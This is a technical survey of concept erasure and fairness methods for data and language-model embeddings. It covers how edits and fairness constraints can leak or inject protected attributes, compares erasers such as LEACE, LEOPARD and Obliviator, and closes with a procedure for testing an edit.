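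Choosing between separate cutoffs and a model that uses proxies therefore involves a trade-off that Lipton and colleagues do not discuss. Separate cutoffs are fairer to individuals within each group because they preserve the order of the scores, but they can add information about the group to the decisions, whereas a model that uses proxies can only pass on residual information.

Even residual information can reach people who did not have it before. In the hiring example, suppose an observer knows an applicant's experience and the decision but has never seen the applicant. If an applicant with little experience gets the job, the observer can infer that they probably have long hair and are therefore more likely to be a woman. Before the decision, this information was only in the hair-length column.

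Lipton and colleagues also point out that such a model creates a perverse incentive, because adding features that predict the protected attribute makes its constraint easier to satisfy, even if those features are irrelevant to the job. A company that follows this incentive collects more residual information about everyone's group.

### Inferring the attribute from a fair model

Fairness training can help or hinder an adversary, depending on what the adversary can see. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) considers an adversary who tries to infer a person's attribute from a model's output. It tests adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that tries to detect the attribute, and exponentiated gradient descent, which enforces equal rates of positive predictions across groups. In both the theory and the experiments, fairness training protected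 people against this attack, though it made the models less useful.

If a yes/no decision has the same approval rate in both groups, the decision carries no information about the applicant's group. Fairness training that equalizes the rates therefore removes any remaining group information from the output. The applicant's other features still contain that information, so the training does not protect against an adversary who can see those features.

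*Dikaios* (2022) introduces an attack that adjusts its cutoff for groups of unequal size, and uses it to audit models trained with fairness constraints. The risk of leaking people's attributes varied widely and unpredictably as the researchers changed the proportions of the groups. A company therefore cannot assume that a method that protected these attributes in one population will do so in another.

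*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies a stronger adversary who wants to recover the attribute of everyone in the training data. This adversary starts with a guess for each person, has the model's predictions for all of them, and knows which fairness constraint the model satisfies. For some constraints, the adversary also needs the true outcomes. The attack changes the guesses as little as possible to make them consistent with the constraint, starting with the least confident ones.

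Suppose a model approves 40 of 100 people. The adversary guesses that 50 are women and 50 are men, and that 10 of the women and 30 of the men were approved. If the adversary knows that the model approves both groups at nearly equal rates, this guess must be wrong. The smallest correction is to relabel 17 of the approved "men" as women, which brings both approval rates to about 40%. The adversary chooses the 17 whose sex was least certain.

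The constraint reveals little by itself. If the adversary knew only that half of the 100 people were women, identifying all the women would take about 96 bits of information. Learning that exactly 20 of the 40 approved people were women would provide fewer than three of those bits. The attack is therefore most useful for correcting a first guess that is already fairly good but has systematic errors.

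Ferry and colleagues tested the attack with two fair-learning methods, four fairness criteria and three datasets, and found that it improved the reconstruction. The attack still worked well when the adversary had to estimate how fair the model was. Keeping the fairness figures secret may therefore offer little protection.

The first guess relies on information remaining in the features or on other outside knowledge. The constraint can add information that the features lack, because training used these people's own labels to satisfy it. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because it applies to a fixed rule, and here the labels of the people under attack helped determine the rule. The inequality still holds for new people, whose labels were not used in training.

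### Leaks through questions about bias

An organisation can try to avoid these problems by keeping the attribute away from its model developers. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) studies an arrangement in which only a compliance team has access to the attribute. The developers submit models, and the team reports the gap between the groups' approval rates on a test dataset.

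One question can be enough to reveal a person's group. Suppose the test data contain 600 people from the advantaged group and 400 from the disadvantaged group, and the developers submit a model that approves only one person. If that person is in the advantaged group, the gap in approval rates is 1/600, or about +0.17 percentage points. Otherwise, it is −1/400, or −0.25 points. If the team reports the gap precisely enough, the developers can tell the person's group from its sign.

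The developers can learn a person's group from the difference between the gaps reported for two ordinary models that agree on everyone except that person. A model that approves only that person would reveal the same information but would look suspicious. The two ordinary models have almost the same accuracy, so neither needs to stand out.

The developers can extend this method to everyone. Each reported gap is a weighted sum of the model's predictions, where each person's weight is 1/600 or −1/400, depending on their group. With as many suitably different models as there are people, the developers can solve the resulting equations for all the weights. If one group is much smaller than the other, they need far fewer models. The number grows in proportion to N log(n/N), where n is the number of people and N is the size of the smaller group.

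All of this information could be new to the developers. The attack works even if the features are unrelated to the attribute, because the compliance team calculates its answers from the labels. Hamman and colleagues propose adding random noise to the answers to make them differentially private. They adjust the amount of noise to the dataset, because adding enough noise to protect the worst possible dataset can make the answers too inaccurate to use.

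## Erasers built to withstand nonlinear models

Transport-based repair can match two groups' full distributions, but it needs to know each person's group. Several recent erasers aim for the same match but use group labels only during fitting, so their edits cannot add information about the attribute. They may still leave some of the original information behind. This is hard to rule out because researchers check for it with probes, and a probe can miss information that a stronger model would find.

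Most of the tests use three sets of text embeddings. The first contains about 22,000 word vectors, which researchers sorted into male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. The second, Bias in Bios, contains about 400,000 online biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The third, DIAL, contains tweets labelled for a task, such as detecting whether the writer is happy or sad, and by "race", which here means whether the tweet is in African-American or Standard American English.

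### FaRM and KRaM

FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023) train a neural network to spread out the vectors of records that share a value of the attribute. They measure spread by the coding rate, the number of bits needed to store each vector to a given precision, which rises as the vectors move apart. If the network spreads out the men's vectors and the women's vectors as far as it can, no region should contain only one group's vectors.

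*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* gives KRaM's objective, which in the notation used here is to maximise

R(X′|K) − λ|R(X′) − b|

X′ is the edited data, K records how similar each pair of records is in the attribute, and b is the coding rate of the original data. The first term rewards the network for separating records with similar attribute values. The second penalises inflating the whole dataset to achieve that separation. FaRM needs a category label for every training record, whereas KRaM can erase other kinds of attribute too, according to *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023). In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) describe both trained networks as functions of the record alone, so both are label-blind.

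Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) object in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that these methods learn invertible functions, which become nearly non-invertible only after training. If someone can undo an edit exactly, the edited data still contain all the original information, including the attribute, however well the edit scrambles it.

### LEOPARD: deleting directions until the groups match

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, is an orthogonal projection, which cannot be undone. It keeps r perpendicular directions and deletes the rest from every record:

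x′ = Px = UUᵀx

The projection has rank r and keeps the directions given by the r columns of U. ALF-QLEACE also deletes directions, but it chooses them by comparing covariances, while LEOPARD compares the groups' whole distributions.

The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two groups, its square is

MMD² = E[k(a,a′)] + E[k(b,b′)] − 2E[k(a,b)]

Here a and a′ are random edited records from one group, and b and b′ are random edited records from the other. The kernel k measures the similarity of two records, from 1 if they are identical down to almost 0 if they are far apart. The MMD is therefore large when records resemble their own group more than the other group. With the Gaussian kernel that LEOPARD uses, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, including their higher-order statistics as well as their means and covariances. LEOPARD uses the labels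 only to sort the training records into groups for this calculation, and the finished projection is the same for every record.

The rank has to be fixed in advance, because sending every record to the same point would also give an MMD of zero. A lower rank removes more of the attribute, along with more of the other information in the data.

An MMD of zero would rule out any linear trace, but training does not reach zero, and strong linear signals remained. When LEOPARD alone kept 150 of the 768 directions in the biography embeddings (a rank of 150), a probe could still identify gender 82.1% of the time. Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced this to 55.9% at the same rank by applying LEACE first and then fitting LEOPARD to the result; guessing would give 53.5%. Without LEACE, they had to cut the rank to 10 to get down to 58.8%. At that rank, a classifier could identify only 53.4% of professions,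 compared with 65.5% for the combined method at rank 150.

The table shows how accurately nonlinear probes predicted each attribute, and how well similar networks did at the useful task.

| Edit | Words: gender | Biographies: gender | Biographies: profession | Tweets: race | Tweets: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 98.6% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 75.7% |
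| FaRM | 52.7% | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 51.8% | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

LEACE hardly affected these probes. On the biographies, LEOPARD hid gender about as well as KRaM and preserved far more information about profession. It also damaged the word vectors less. Their similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.70 before the edit, 0.64 after LEOPARD and under 0.60 after FaRM or KRaM. On the tweets, LEOPARD did worse than FaRM and KRaM on both measures, even though it deleted 285 of the 300 directions. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear projection, which has to delete many directions to remove an attribute that the embeddings encode nonlinearly.

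They also report the minimum description length, by which FaRM looks best on the biographies, with 237 kilobits against 192 for LEOPARD. But they measured it on 100,000 people, and stating each person's gender would take only 100 kilobits. The probes must have made confident mistakes to exceed that. Above 100 kilobits, a higher figure may therefore reflect how badly a probe overfitted more than how little information was left.

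### Obliviator: erasing in rounds

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, start from a different measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Imagine searching for a smooth function of the record and a function of the attribute that vary together as strongly as possible. HSIC adds up the squared covariances of the best such pair, the next best and so on. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the record and the attribute are independent. The estimate from n records is

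HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²

where K contains the similarity of each pair of records, L contains the similarity of their attribute values, and H subtracts averages. If records with the same attribute value tend to resemble each other, the two similarity matrices line up and HSIC is high.

Obliviator lowers HSIC over several rounds, each with two steps:

1. Train a small network to reduce the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the output related to the original record and to the input of the current round. If labels for the useful task are available, a "supervised" version also keeps the output related to those.
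2. Among functions of that output that have zero covariance with the attribute, find the ones most related to the information worth keeping. Their values become the input to the next round.

Obliviator uses the attribute only to fit these functions. Every new record passes through the same chain regardless of its group, so Obliviator is label-blind too.

Working in rounds helps Obliviator erase gender more completely. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network with the same objective, its output lost information about both gender and profession, then began to oscillate without ever hiding gender completely. Obliviator reduced the accuracy of gender predictions to the level of guessing, but the last part was slow. On biographies represented by BERT, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70% in 22 seconds, but took 324 seconds to fall from 60% to the level of guessing.

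Each round gives an intermediate result, so Akbari and colleagues could plot task accuracy against attribute accuracy as the erasure proceeded. At every level of attribute accuracy, Obliviator kept more task accuracy than the methods they compared it with, including FaRM and KRaM. Using task labels usually helped most near the end of the curve, where the remaining information about the attribute was hardest to separate from the rest.

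Their adversary was also stronger than Saillenfest and Lemberger's. For each edit, they trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines and reported whichever did best. On BERT's ordinary representations, the adversary still predicted the attribute 8 to 12 percentage points better than guessing after the best existing eraser was applied, depending on the dataset. When they fine-tuned BERT on the task first, the gap was 12 to 14 points. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's test, KRaM had brought accuracy on the biographies within 3 points of guessing. The experiments differ in other ways, so the stronger adversary may not explain the whole difference.

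### Giving the label to the decoder

Simai and colleagues propose using the attribute in a more unusual place, the decoder of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a record and a decoder tries to reconstruct it. In their method, the encoder receives only the record, while the decoder receives the encoder's output and the record's attribute. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the HSIC between the encoder's output and the attribute.

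Since the decoder gets the attribute separately, the encoder can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse. After training, the encoder's output is the edited record, and the analyst needs neither the decoder nor the label.

Reconstruction is also a principled way to preserve information. If the edited record X′ is a function of X and is independent of the attribute Z, then

I(X;X′) = H(X|Z) − H(X|X′,Z)

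The edit cannot change the first term. The second term is the uncertainty about the original record that remains once someone has X′ and Z. It is zero if the decoder can reconstruct the record perfectly, in which case X′ has kept as much information as independence allows. Obliviator uses HSIC for preservation as well as for erasure. Simai and colleagues show that using it for preservation can go wrong, because multiplying every edited vector by a small number changes the HSIC between the edited and original vectors but destroys no information.

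On the BERT biographies, when gender could be predicted with about 56% accuracy, the autoencoder preserved about 74% accuracy on profession, compared with about 56% for Obliviator without task labels and 61% with them. The advantage held for three other language models. With DeepSeek, for example, the autoencoder left accuracy at about 57% for gender and 76% for profession. Each result is the best of five training runs, which inflates the absolute numbers, though the researchers say they applied the same protocol to every method.

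### Steering brings the label back

Operators can also use the decoder for steering, which means changing a model's internal state so that the model behaves as if an attribute had another value. They pass the encoder's output to the decoder with a different label, such as "non-toxic" for a toxic prompt.

Simai and colleagues compared this with simpler steering methods by training new probes on the steered states. Probes identified toxic prompts 86.8% of the time from the untouched states of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model. They did so 99.2% of the time after mean matching, which shifts one group's average onto the other's, and every time after activation addition, which adds a fixed vector. Adding the same vector to every state would not have made the groups easier to tell apart, so the shift must have depended on each state's label, which makes this a case of backfiring in a language model.

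The same happened with gender in Llama-2-7B, where the probes' accuracy rose from 78.1% to 93.8% after mean matching and to 99.3% after activation addition. Matching covariances as well as means had mixed results, as QLEACE did on images, lowering accuracy to 71.3% for toxicity but raising it to 89.1% for gender. The autoencoder was the only one of the four methods to reduce both, with accuracy on its converted states falling to 77.1% for toxicity and 63.3% for gender.

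In the gender results, new probes did better on states edited by the other methods than on untouched states. Simai and colleagues present these results as a failure to remove the original gender, but residual information alone does not explain the improvement.

### What a failed probe proves

If a probe predicts the attribute on new data better than guessing would, the edit has left information behind. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may have been too simple, badly trained or given too few examples.

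Akbari and colleagues used a single four-layer network to erase gender, and their neural network probes then predicted it no better than guessing. A support vector machine, which can draw very fine boundaries between nearby points, was right about 80% of the time on the same data. After they reduced the number of dimensions using the second step of Obliviator and retrained the neural networks, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The dimension reduction was a fixed function of the edited records, so it could not have added any information about gender, and the networks had failed earlier because the data were hard to learn from.

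Saillenfest and Lemberger's probes were a weaker test than those of Simai and colleagues. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained theirs for at most 20 passes through the data and reported the average accuracy over five runs. Simai and colleagues used larger networks, trained them for up to 200 passes and kept the best of three attempts. The best attempt is more relevant than the average if an adversary can retry as often as they like.

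Even a strong probe may not be the best one for a particular dataset. When Simai and colleagues tried other kinds of probe on their own erased tweets, a four-layer network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% expected from guessing. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each tweet the label of the most similar training tweets, reached 57.3%.

Akbari and colleagues also check whether a flexible probe can fit its own training data. If the probe cannot memorise the labels, that suggests records from different groups overlap. They caution that a sufficiently flexible model can memorise almost any finite dataset, so the check depends on choosing a reasonable level of flexibility.

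Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training a probe. They computed the HSIC between the edited records and the attribute, then recomputed it 500 times with the attribute labels shuffled. The test rejects independence if the real value is higher than almost all the shuffled ones. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size.

| Data | Sample size | Unedited: rejections out of 20 | Autoencoder: rejections out of 20 |
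|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled for mentions of other users | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Same | 2,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Same | 5,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Same | 2,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Same | 5,000 | 20 | 10 |

Chance alone would produce about one rejection in 20. The edit looks perfect with 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 there is clearly some remaining dependence, though far weaker than before. A claim of complete erasure should therefore include the amount of data used in the test.

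As in the continuous example, average accuracy can be close to guessing even when a leak identifies a small share of records with certainty.

### When perfect erasure is possible

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues approach the problem from the other end and ask how much information can survive if the edited record reveals nothing at all about the attribute. Replacing every record with the same value always achieves perfect erasure, but nothing useful is left. In general, if X′ is independent of Z, then

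I(X;X′) ≤ H(X|Z)

An edited record can therefore preserve at most as much information about the original as there is uncertainty about the original once its group is known. The autoencoder would reach this same maximum with perfect reconstruction.

In their example, group 0 contains the records x₁ and x₂, group 1 contains x₃ and x₄, and all four are equally common. An eraser can turn x₁ and x₃ into one value, and x₂ and x₄ into another. The original record carried two bits, one of which was the group, and the edited record keeps only the other. This works because the two groups have the same list of probabilities attached to different records, so the eraser can pair each record in one group with an equally likely record in the other. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues propose such matching probabilities as the condition for reaching the maximum.

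If the probabilities differ, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser has to randomise, which loses some information. In the edited column from the yes/no example, group 0 has the value 0.05 for half of its records and 1.05 for the other half, while group 1 has −0.05 for 40% and 0.95 for 60%. An eraser could turn the lower value in each group into 0 and the higher value into 1, except that it turns 0.95 into 0 one time in six. Both groups are then half zeros and half ones. The result preserves 0.80 bits of information about the edited column, out of a maximum of 0.99.

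This eraser doesn't use a record's group label, but it can apply a different rule to each group because no value occurs in both. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume this throughout. In the original yes/no column, both groups have zeros and ones, so the analyst could apply separate rules only by looking up the label. Their method also requires the groups' probability distributions. Analysts must estimate these distributions for real embeddings, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer holds exactly.

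In synthetic tests, the method reached the maximum when the groups' probabilities matched, while FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute but collapsed the records into a small region. The researchers also used the method to remove gender from word vectors and religion from the embeddings of online comments, where it leaked less than the other methods and preserved about as much information as the nonlinear ones. They measured leakage with a classifier, so even these results depend on how good it was.

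### When the attribute and the useful signal overlap

Perfect erasure can require losing only a little information. If an attribute has two equally common values, the bound sets a minimum loss of at most one bit, though that bit may contain much of what the analyst wanted.

Suppose 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy and 80% of those in the other are sad, and the two dialects are equally common. A prediction that is independent of dialect must label the same share of each group happy. If it labels half of each group happy, at least 30% of each group get the wrong label, and no other share gives a lower overall error rate. After perfect erasure, even an ideal classifier therefore cannot exceed 70% accuracy, while someone who knew only the dialect could get 80%.

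Akbari and colleagues varied this overlap in an experiment on DIAL. The columns below show the share of happy tweets that were in African-American English, with the shares reversed for sad tweets. The entries show the accuracy of sentiment predictions at each stage of erasure.

| Accuracy of race predictions | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
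| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Hiding race lowered performance by less than one percentage point with no overlap and by almost 15 with the greatest overlap. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. That may explain much of the loss if the skew comes only from how they picked the tweets. If the same skew exists in the population, some of the loss is unavoidable even with a better sample.

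Overlap also violates the main assumption behind the autoencoder's guarantee, which is that each record combines the attribute with other content that is statistically independent of it. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of violating this assumption. They generated records from three random numbers and an attribute with four values, and gradually increased the attribute's dependence on the first number until the number completely determined the attribute.

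The encoder's output hid the attribute at every level of dependence, with probes staying near the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. As the dependence increased, the first number became steadily harder to recover, while the second and third remained almost perfectly recoverable. Steering also worsened, with the average squared error of the converted records rising from 0.011 to 0.206, compared with about 1.5 for unconverted records. Violating the assumption therefore reduced what the edit could preserve but did not expose the attribute, at least in a simulation where the researchers knew exactly which information overlapped.

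With real text, it is harder to say how much of the loss is unavoidable. When Akbari and colleagues applied supervised Obliviator to the biographies, profession accuracy fell much less with DeepSeek's representations than with BERT's. The people and their professions were the same, so much of the loss with BERT must have come from how its representations mixed gender and profession, or from the eraser's limited ability to separate them.

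## Conditions under which an edit does not leak the attribute

An edit leaks nothing about the attribute if and only if the edited data have the same distribution in every group. A probe that fails to predict the attribute does not prove that this condition holds. Matching only the means, or the means and covariances, is enough for some distributions but not for others.

### Equal distributions in every group

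Let X′ = T(X, Z) be the edited record. The claim is that I(X′;Z) = 0 exactly when every value v is equally probable in every group. (For continuous features, densities replace probabilities.) The proof uses Bayes' rule:

Pr(Z = z | X′ = v) = Pr(Z = z) × Pr(X′ = v | Z = z) / Pr(X′ = v)

If every group has the same distribution, that distribution is also the overall one, so the last two terms cancel and seeing v does not change the probability of any group. H(Z|X′) therefore equals H(Z), and the mutual information is zero.

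Conversely, if the mutual information is zero, X′ and Z are independent, so observing a value of X′ does not change the probability of any group. The last two terms must then cancel for every value that occurs, so X′ has the same distribution within each group as it does overall.

The proof holds whether or not the edit used the label. X′ must include everything the reader receives, including the outcome column, because columns that each satisfy the condition can still reveal the group together. In *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, Xu and Strohmer (2022) consider an extreme case in which the outcome is a multiple of the attribute. Editing the features cannot hide the attribute from someone who also has that outcome, so they list a stricter alternative, which requires the features and outcome together to be independent of the attribute.

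An edit without randomness can sometimes meet the condition only by destroying the feature. In the yes/no example, a fixed rule for each group can either keep two values or merge them into one. If it keeps two, the records split 50/50 in group 0 and 40/60 in group 1, so the groups can match only if everyone gets the same value. Quirke and Belrose acknowledge this kind of limit in a footnote, where they point out that no deterministic map can turn a single repeated value into a bell curve.

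If an edit does not meet the condition, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a lower limit on the leak. An edit that keeps u bits of information about the original record must leak at least u − H(X|Z) bits about the group. The shifted yes/no feature keeps all 0.993 bits of the original, and H(X|Z) is 0.985, so the shift had to leak at least 0.007 bits, but it leaked a full bit.

### When shifting the means is enough

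Oracle LEACE subtracts each group's average and adds the overall average. It therefore satisfies the condition if and only if the groups' deviations from their own averages have the same distribution. That distribution can have any shape, including one that is skewed or has several peaks.

The yes/no feature fails this test. The deviations are −0.5 and +0.5 in group 0, but −0.6 and +0.4 in group 1.

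In practice an analyst has to estimate the averages. Suppose two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst estimates each average from 1,000 records. The estimated gap between the groups will typically be off by about 0.045, so the edited curves will end up that far apart, and the best guess of a record's group will be right about 50.9% of the time. A small error causes only a small leak here because the data is smooth. If the feature were yes/no, even a tiny error would give each group its own pair of values, so the edited value would reveal the group.

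### When equal means and covariances are enough

A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, and it stays Gaussian when shifted or stretched. QLEACE is therefore exact if every group is Gaussian. Xu and Strohmer use the same map to make data fairer. They call its result a "pseudo-barycenter" and show that it equals the true barycenter when the groups are Gaussian.

The result extends to elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses or, in higher dimensions, ellipsoids. *Generalizing Point Embeddings using the Wasserstein Space of Elliptical Distributions* (Muzellec and Cuturi, 2018) describes each distribution by its mean, a matrix that sets the proportions of the ellipse, and a function that determines how the density changes with distance from the centre. The covariance is the matrix multiplied by a constant that depends only on that function.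 So if all groups share the function and have equal means and covariances, their distributions are identical.

For example, suppose the records of group 0 evenly fill an ellipse 4 units wide and 2 high, and those of an equally large group 1 evenly fill an ellipse 2 wide and 4 high. QLEACE turns both into the same evenly filled disc, 3 units across, so the edited records carry no information about the group. When QLEACE edited the square of possible two-pixel images, it produced two different rhombuses, because a square is not elliptical.

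Groups with different radial shapes can be told apart even when their means and covariances are equal. Suppose group 0 evenly fills a disc of radius 2, and group 1 follows a round two-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Both have a variance of 1 in every direction, so QLEACE changes nothing. But 13.5% of group 1 lies outside the disc, where group 0 has no records, and the best guess of a record's group is right 64% of the time.

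An analyst could fix this by applying the quantile map to each record's distance from the centre and leaving its direction unchanged. *Parseval's Identity and Optimal Transport Maps* (2018) shows that finding the barycentre reduces to a one-dimensional problem of this kind when elliptical groups share a correlation structure but differ in their radial parts.

In that example the leak is residual. QLEACE can also inject information when the groups' shapes differ, as it does with the yes/no feature. It turns the values in group 0 into 0.055 and 1.045, and those in group 1 into −0.056 and 0.954. Both groups now have a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.245, but they share no values. With one feature, QLEACE only shifts and rescales each group, so it cannot change the group's skewness. Group 0 is symmetrical and group 1 is not, so no shift and rescaling could make them match.

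The Gaussian results extend to a family of distributions made by stretching and shifting one shape if there is only one feature, or if there are several and the groups are stretched along the same axes. *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2015) states that they extend to any such family. This is not true in general, because two stretches along different axes combine into a stretch and a rotation, and the rotation changes the distribution unless the shape is round.

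Suppose both groups start as the same evenly filled square, which is then stretched to twice its length parallel to a side in group 0 and along a diagonal in group 1. QLEACE makes the covariances equal but leaves one shape slightly rotated relative to the other, so about 5% of each group lies where the other group has no records.

According to the same paper, an edit that makes the groups' distributions identical can be as small as the QLEACE edit only if QLEACE already makes them identical. Otherwise it must be larger, though the difference may be small. In the continuous example, the quantile map's average squared change is 0.0083, 9% more than QLEACE's 0.0076.

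### Fitting a label-blind rule on separate people

By the data processing inequality, a fixed label-blind rule cannot add information about the group. That guarantee can fail if the analyst fits the rule on the same records they release, because the rule then depends on those people's labels.

Suppose four people belong to two groups of two, and an analyst fits LEACE on their records. After the edit, one feature is constant and the other has the values 1, 2, 4 and 5. LEACE gives the two groups equal averages, so the values in each group must add up to 6. The only possible split is 1 with 5 and 2 with 4. A reader who knows the method can therefore recover the groups, although not which is which, even though applying the edit requires no labels.

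The problem is worst when there are at least as many features as people. A linear prediction can then usually fit every label in the sample perfectly, so LEACE makes the same edit as Oracle LEACE. The only pattern it removes across the people in the table is that of their labels. A reader can calculate which pattern is missing and recover the two groups. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so a table of a few hundred people could be exposed this way. With many more people than features, the equal group averages give the reader fewer equations than unknown labels, and the split becomes much harder to find.

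The remedy is to fit the rule on different people. If D is the fitting data and the released records are independent of it, then

I(f_D(X);Z|D) ≤ I(X;Z)

Given D, the rule f_D is fixed, so the data processing inequality applies even if the reader knows the rule and all of D. The group averages in the released data will be only approximately equal, but the remaining difference is residual information. This argument requires that no one appear in both D and the released data. The analyst also cannot split the table in half, edit each half with a rule fitted on the other, and release both, because each person's label would then affect the published values of the other half.

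Fitting an edit on separate data does not prevent a leak if the edit uses each record's own label, because applying the edit still introduces that label into the data. Cross-validation did not stop the leak from confound regression for the same reason.

*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) describes the same mistake in studies that combine data from several sites and give ComBat the target variable. ComBat then requires the test records' targets, even if researchers split the training and test data correctly. According to the paper, this approach is still common.

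### Adding noise

An analyst might try to hide the leak by adding random noise to the edited values. Suppose the noise in the yes/no example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The four exact values become four overlapping curves, centred on −0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 1.05. The best guess is now group 1 for noisy values below −0.09, group 0 from −0.09 to 0.49, group 1 from 0.49 to 1.07, and group 0 above 1.07.

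This rule is right for 60.0% of group 0 and 60.2% of group 1. The total variation distance between the groups is therefore about 0.20, by the formula del Barrio and colleagues give for the lowest possible error.

| Data | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|
| Original feature | 55.0% |
| Original feature with noise | 54.9% |
| Shifted feature | 100% |
| Shifted feature with noise | 60.1% |

The noise removes most of the leak, but adding it without shifting the feature would have been better. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly two thirds of the feature's own, to bring the accuracy of the best guess from the shifted feature back to 55%.

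No amount of this noise would make the two distributions identical. The average cubed deviation from the mean is 0 in group 0 and −0.048 in group 1. Adding independent, symmetric noise changes neither number. More generally, independent Gaussian noise can make two different distributions harder to tell apart, but it can never make them identical.

The accuracy for individual records can also differ from the average. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a record that comes out at 1.5 has a 74% chance of belonging to group 0. If the analyst publishes 100 copies of the table with fresh noise in each, a reader can average them to reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.02 and expose the four values again.

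Differential privacy can limit what any single value reveals. To guarantee that no published value gives a reader more than 55% confidence about the group, ε must be about 0.2. Laplace noise, the standard method for a single number, would then add errors averaging 5.5 in size to a feature whose original values are 0 and 1. *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (2021) finds that differentially private noise is effective for repairing data when ε is far below 1, but makes the data less useful.

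### Protection against a limited reader

An edit protects against every predictor if the edited data has the same distribution for every value of the attribute. A weaker match protects only against a specified class of predictors, and the whole process from receiving the data to guessing the attribute must belong to that class. For example, equal means do not protect against a nonlinear process whose first step is a linear model.

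Ravfogel and colleagues prove that protection can sometimes carry over to a second model. Suppose no linear cutoff predicts a binary attribute better than a constant guess. If a linear classifier trained on the same data makes a yes/no decision, another linear cutoff cannot recover the attribute from that decision, because one cutoff applied to the result of another is still a single cutoff. The argument fails when there are more than two possible decisions, as in their example with four quadrants. Equal means are not enough to satisfy the assumption, since a cutoff at 1 correctly identifies the group for 75% of the shifted yes/no records.

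Xu and Strohmer say that matching means and covariances across groups hides the attribute from methods that use only those statistics. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, is one such method. They also give K-means as an example, but K-means sorts records into clusters by distance and can still separate the groups. If it looks for four clusters in the yes/no feature after QLEACE, it can find the four values, each of which belongs to only one group.

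A frozen model is the most limited reader because it applies one fixed function g. Its output does not leak the attribute if g(X′) has the same distribution in every group, even if X′ does not. EleutherAI suggested using Oracle LEACE on frozen models because they cannot learn the pattern it leaves, but their output distributions may still differ between groups.

Suppose a frozen model approves every record with a value of at least 1. On the original yes/no feature, it approves 50% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. After the shift, it still approves 50% of group 0 but nobody in group 1, because their yes answers are now 0.95. The edit has widened the gap from 10 percentage points to 50 without any retraining. If the model's cutoff were 0.5, the edit would change none of its decisions, so the gap would stay at 10 points.

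### How to test an edit

These conditions suggest the following procedure:

1. List everything the recipient will have, including the outcome column and any earlier version of the data. Test it all together, because the equal-distribution condition applies to the whole collection.
2. Try to run the edit on a new record without its label. If this works and the rule was fitted on other people, the edit cannot inject information, and the remaining tests measure only what it failed to remove. If the rule was fitted on the people in the release, fit it again on separate data.
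3. If the edit needs the label, compare the groups before editing. For a mean shift, subtract each group's average and compare the full distributions of what remains. For QLEACE, whiten each group separately, then check that distances from the centre have the same distribution in every group and that no direction is favoured. Features with few possible values or hard limits are likely to fail.
4. Train several kinds of model to predict the attribute, once from the original data and once from the edited data, and test them on people not used in training. Edit the test records exactly as the released records will be edited. If any model does better on the edited data, the edit has backfired. Include trees and nearest-neighbour methods, since a guarantee against one class of predictor says nothing about the others.
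5. Measure the leak in bits as well as in accuracy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that mutual information is difficult to estimate from a finite sample, but a trained model gives a lower bound, as *LEACE* points out. Subtract the model's average cross-entropy on the test records, in bits, from H(Z). Apart from sampling error, the true leak is at least this large.
6. Repeat the test with shuffled features, as in the confound regression studies. Success on new records is evidence of injected information, but failure does not rule it out.
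7. Work out how small a leak the test could have detected. With 10,000 test records, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, so the test could easily miss the 50.9% in the bell-curve example. Check the most confident predictions separately, since a few exposed records barely change the average.
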